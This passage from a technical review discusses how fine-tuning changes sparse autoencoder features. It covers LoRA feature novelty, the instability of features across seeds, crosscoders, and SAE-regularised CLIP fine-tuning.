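The frozen SAEs kept their decoder angles, but fine-tuning changed which features are active together, and this also affects interference. If someone separates the pairs of features that are often active together in one version of a model, different pairs may often be active together after fine-tuning.

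### Whether LoRA adds new features

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained LoRA adapters for Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instruction-following examples, subtracted the original model's activations from the adapted model's, and trained new SAEs on the differences. The study then compared each new decoder direction with its closest match among the 16,384 directions of an SAE for the original model. The closest matches had an average cosine similarity of about 0.071, and at most 0.02% of the new features had a match above 0.7.

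Prasanth K reports medians between 0.0655 and 0.0671 and compares them with an expected cosine of about 0 for random directions. But 0 is the average for a single random pair, while each new feature's score is its highest cosine in 16,384 comparisons. Cosines between random directions in 3,584 dimensions have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{3584} = 0.017$, and the largest of 16,384 is usually about 0.066. So the typical new feature matched the old dictionary no better than a random direction would.

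That could mean the adapter writes in entirely new directions, or simply that training left many of the new SAEs' directions close to their random starting points. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) forced every decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, and the SAEs still performed competitively on standard measures. Good reconstruction of the differences therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

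The adapter might also change many existing features at once. If a new direction combines $m$ perpendicular old features in equal parts, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 200 features, each cosine is only about 0.07, even though the direction is made entirely of old features.

In a second comparison, which used the 256 main directions of each dictionary, the average angle between the two subspaces was about 74°, slightly smaller than the 77° or so expected for random subspaces of that size. The original SAE also reconstructed the differences between original and adapted activations badly, with errors larger than the differences themselves. But it had learned to reconstruct whole activations, so these differences were an unfamiliar kind of input. A fairer test would run the original and adapted activations through the SAE separately and compare the results.

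Prasanth K acknowledges that the study did not compare two SAEs trained independently on the original model. The adapted models also gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so the study couldn't link the new directions to any behaviour. The study does not establish whether LoRA creates new features.

### An old dictionary or a new one

To measure drift, researchers must either keep the old SAE, which may no longer fit the model, or train a new one. A quick way to check the old SAE's fit is to measure the share of variance it fails to explain. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports this share for Gemma 3 1B after half the model's weights were removed. With a pruning method called Wanda, the unexplained share rose only from 0.011 to 0.024. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 0.077 and cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. Chopra doesn't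 report the unexplained share, so poor fit could account for some of the drift in that study.

A new SAE fits better but may differ from the old one by chance. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained from different seeds using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. In Pythia 160M, only 42% of 32,768 features had a close counterpart. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher with longer training, and ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones.

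Feature stability also depends on how many features are active. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active per token, and almost none with 256. Crowding by neighbouring features was a good predictor of whether a feature would recur, and a much better one than how often it activates. This complicates any test of a geometry edit, because changing the crowding may also change which features recur in a new SAE.

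Initializing SAEs with the same random seed makes them look more similar, but some of that similarity is artificial. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one earlier SAE design to shared initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Google's Gemma Scope collection were initialized with the same seed, which casts doubt on earlier reports of matching features across its layers.

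Training several SAEs with different seeds for each version of the model helps distinguish drift caused by fine-tuning from variation between seeds. Suppose two SAEs for the original model share 42% of their features. If an SAE for the fine-tuned model also shares about 42% with each of them, there is no sign of drift. If it shares only 15%, fine-tuning has probably caused drift, provided that SAEs for the fine-tuned model also share about 42% of their features with one another.

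*PhysSAE* (2026), which examines networks that solve physics equations, compares its feature matches with matches between random dictionaries, a baseline the LoRA study lacks. It also compares where features activate, since two features can respond to the same inputs even when their decoder directions differ. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a new SAE at every saved stage of a model's training and matches features by their activations alone. If individual features still don't match, Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest comparing the subspaces those features span.

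A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so their features don't have to be matched afterward, but it can miss small changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), standard BatchTopK crosscoders found the relevant features in at most five of ten narrowly fine-tuned models. A version that reserves features for differences between the models found the relevant ones in all ten.

Testing whether a geometry edit lasts also requires giving an unedited copy of the model the same further training. If $C$ is the cosine between two features, averaged over several SAEs, the share of the edit that remains is

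$$\frac{C_{\text{edited, after}} - C_{\text{unedited, after}}}{C_{\text{edited, before}} - C_{\text{unedited, before}}}$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the further training. Suppose an edit lowers a cosine from 0.40 to 0.10, and further training takes the edited model to 0.20 and the unedited one to 0.38. Then $-0.18/-0.30$, or 60%, of the edit remains. Without the unedited copy, it would look like 67%.

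### Holding features in place during fine-tuning

Instead of measuring drift afterwards, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, penalised it during training. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features, 16 of them active at a time, on the image representations of an unmodified CLIP model. They froze the SAE and fine-tuned CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs, with two terms added to the loss:

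$$\lambda_1\,\|\Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k\,:\,s_k^0 = 0} |s_k|$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the change in an image's representation, $\Delta s$ is the change in its feature activations, $W_d$ is the matrix of decoder directions, and $p$ is the number of features. The second term penalises activating any feature that was inactive for that image in the original model ($s_k^0 = 0$). Since exactly 16 features are active, each newly active feature displaces one that was active before. Features that were already active can change in strength without adding to this term.

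The first term discourages changes that the SAE doesn't capture, because $\Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s$ is exactly the change in the SAE's reconstruction error. Morelli and colleagues describe the term as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary, but 2,048 directions in a 512-dimensional space probably span all of it, so that restriction would rule out nothing.

They compared the method, SAE-FT, with ordinary fine-tuning, with averaging the old and new weights (WiSE-FT), and with a plain penalty on $\|\Delta r\|^2$:

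| Training | Overlap with original active features | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on four altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.22 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary | 0.19 | 1.28 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 0.43 | 0.65 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Plain penalty | 0.67 | 0.23 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.78 | 0.25 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The altered versions include sketches and unusually difficult photographs. After ordinary fine-tuning, the old SAE reconstructed representations worse than a constant guess of their average, so the low overlap in that row partly reflects the old SAE's poor fit. The old SAE still fitted under either penalty, so those overlap figures are easier to trust.

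SAE-FT preserved more of the original features than the plain penalty did, as expected, because its loss penalises replacing them. Its accuracy was only 0.1 points higher, about the variation between training runs, and the two methods tied on average across four other image collections. SAE-FT did better on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar locations, scoring 38.1 against 34.7 on a combined measure of precision and recall, though its score varied by 1.6 between runs.

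Preparing the SAE took only about 70 minutes, compared with roughly 18 hours of fine-tuning. Across the range tested, a stronger penalty raised accuracy on the altered versions from 64.3% to 64.7% but lowered it on ImageNet itself from 83.2% to 82.5%. The method depends on a well-chosen SAE. Using 32 active features instead of 16, with the same penalty weights, lowered accuracy on one altered version from 52.6% to 46.3%. *From Weights to Features* (2026) proposes a similar penalty on feature drift for language models that learn a series of tasks through LoRA.

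Neither term in the loss takes account of how far apart the features are, so Morelli and colleagues also tried a distance-aware version. It treats an image's feature activations as shares of a fixed total and measures the cheapest way to turn the old distribution into the new one. Moving weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ costs

$$1 - \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

per unit. Replacing a feature with a close neighbour at a cosine of 0.9 costs 0.1, and replacing it with a perpendicular one costs 1. This version matched the main method's accuracy on ImageNet but had a lower average on the altered versions. One possible reason is that it also penalises shifting weight between features that were already active, which the main method allows. When the main method corrected a pirate ship that CLIP had mistaken for a schooner, for example, it strengthened the "pirate ship" feature and weakened the "schooner"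 one, and both had been active from the start.

The distance-aware loss uses the angles between SAE features as a fixed measure of similarity but doesn't keep them from changing. To preserve a geometry edit with a method like this, researchers would have to train the SAE on the edited model. Otherwise, the penalty would pull the model back to its old features.
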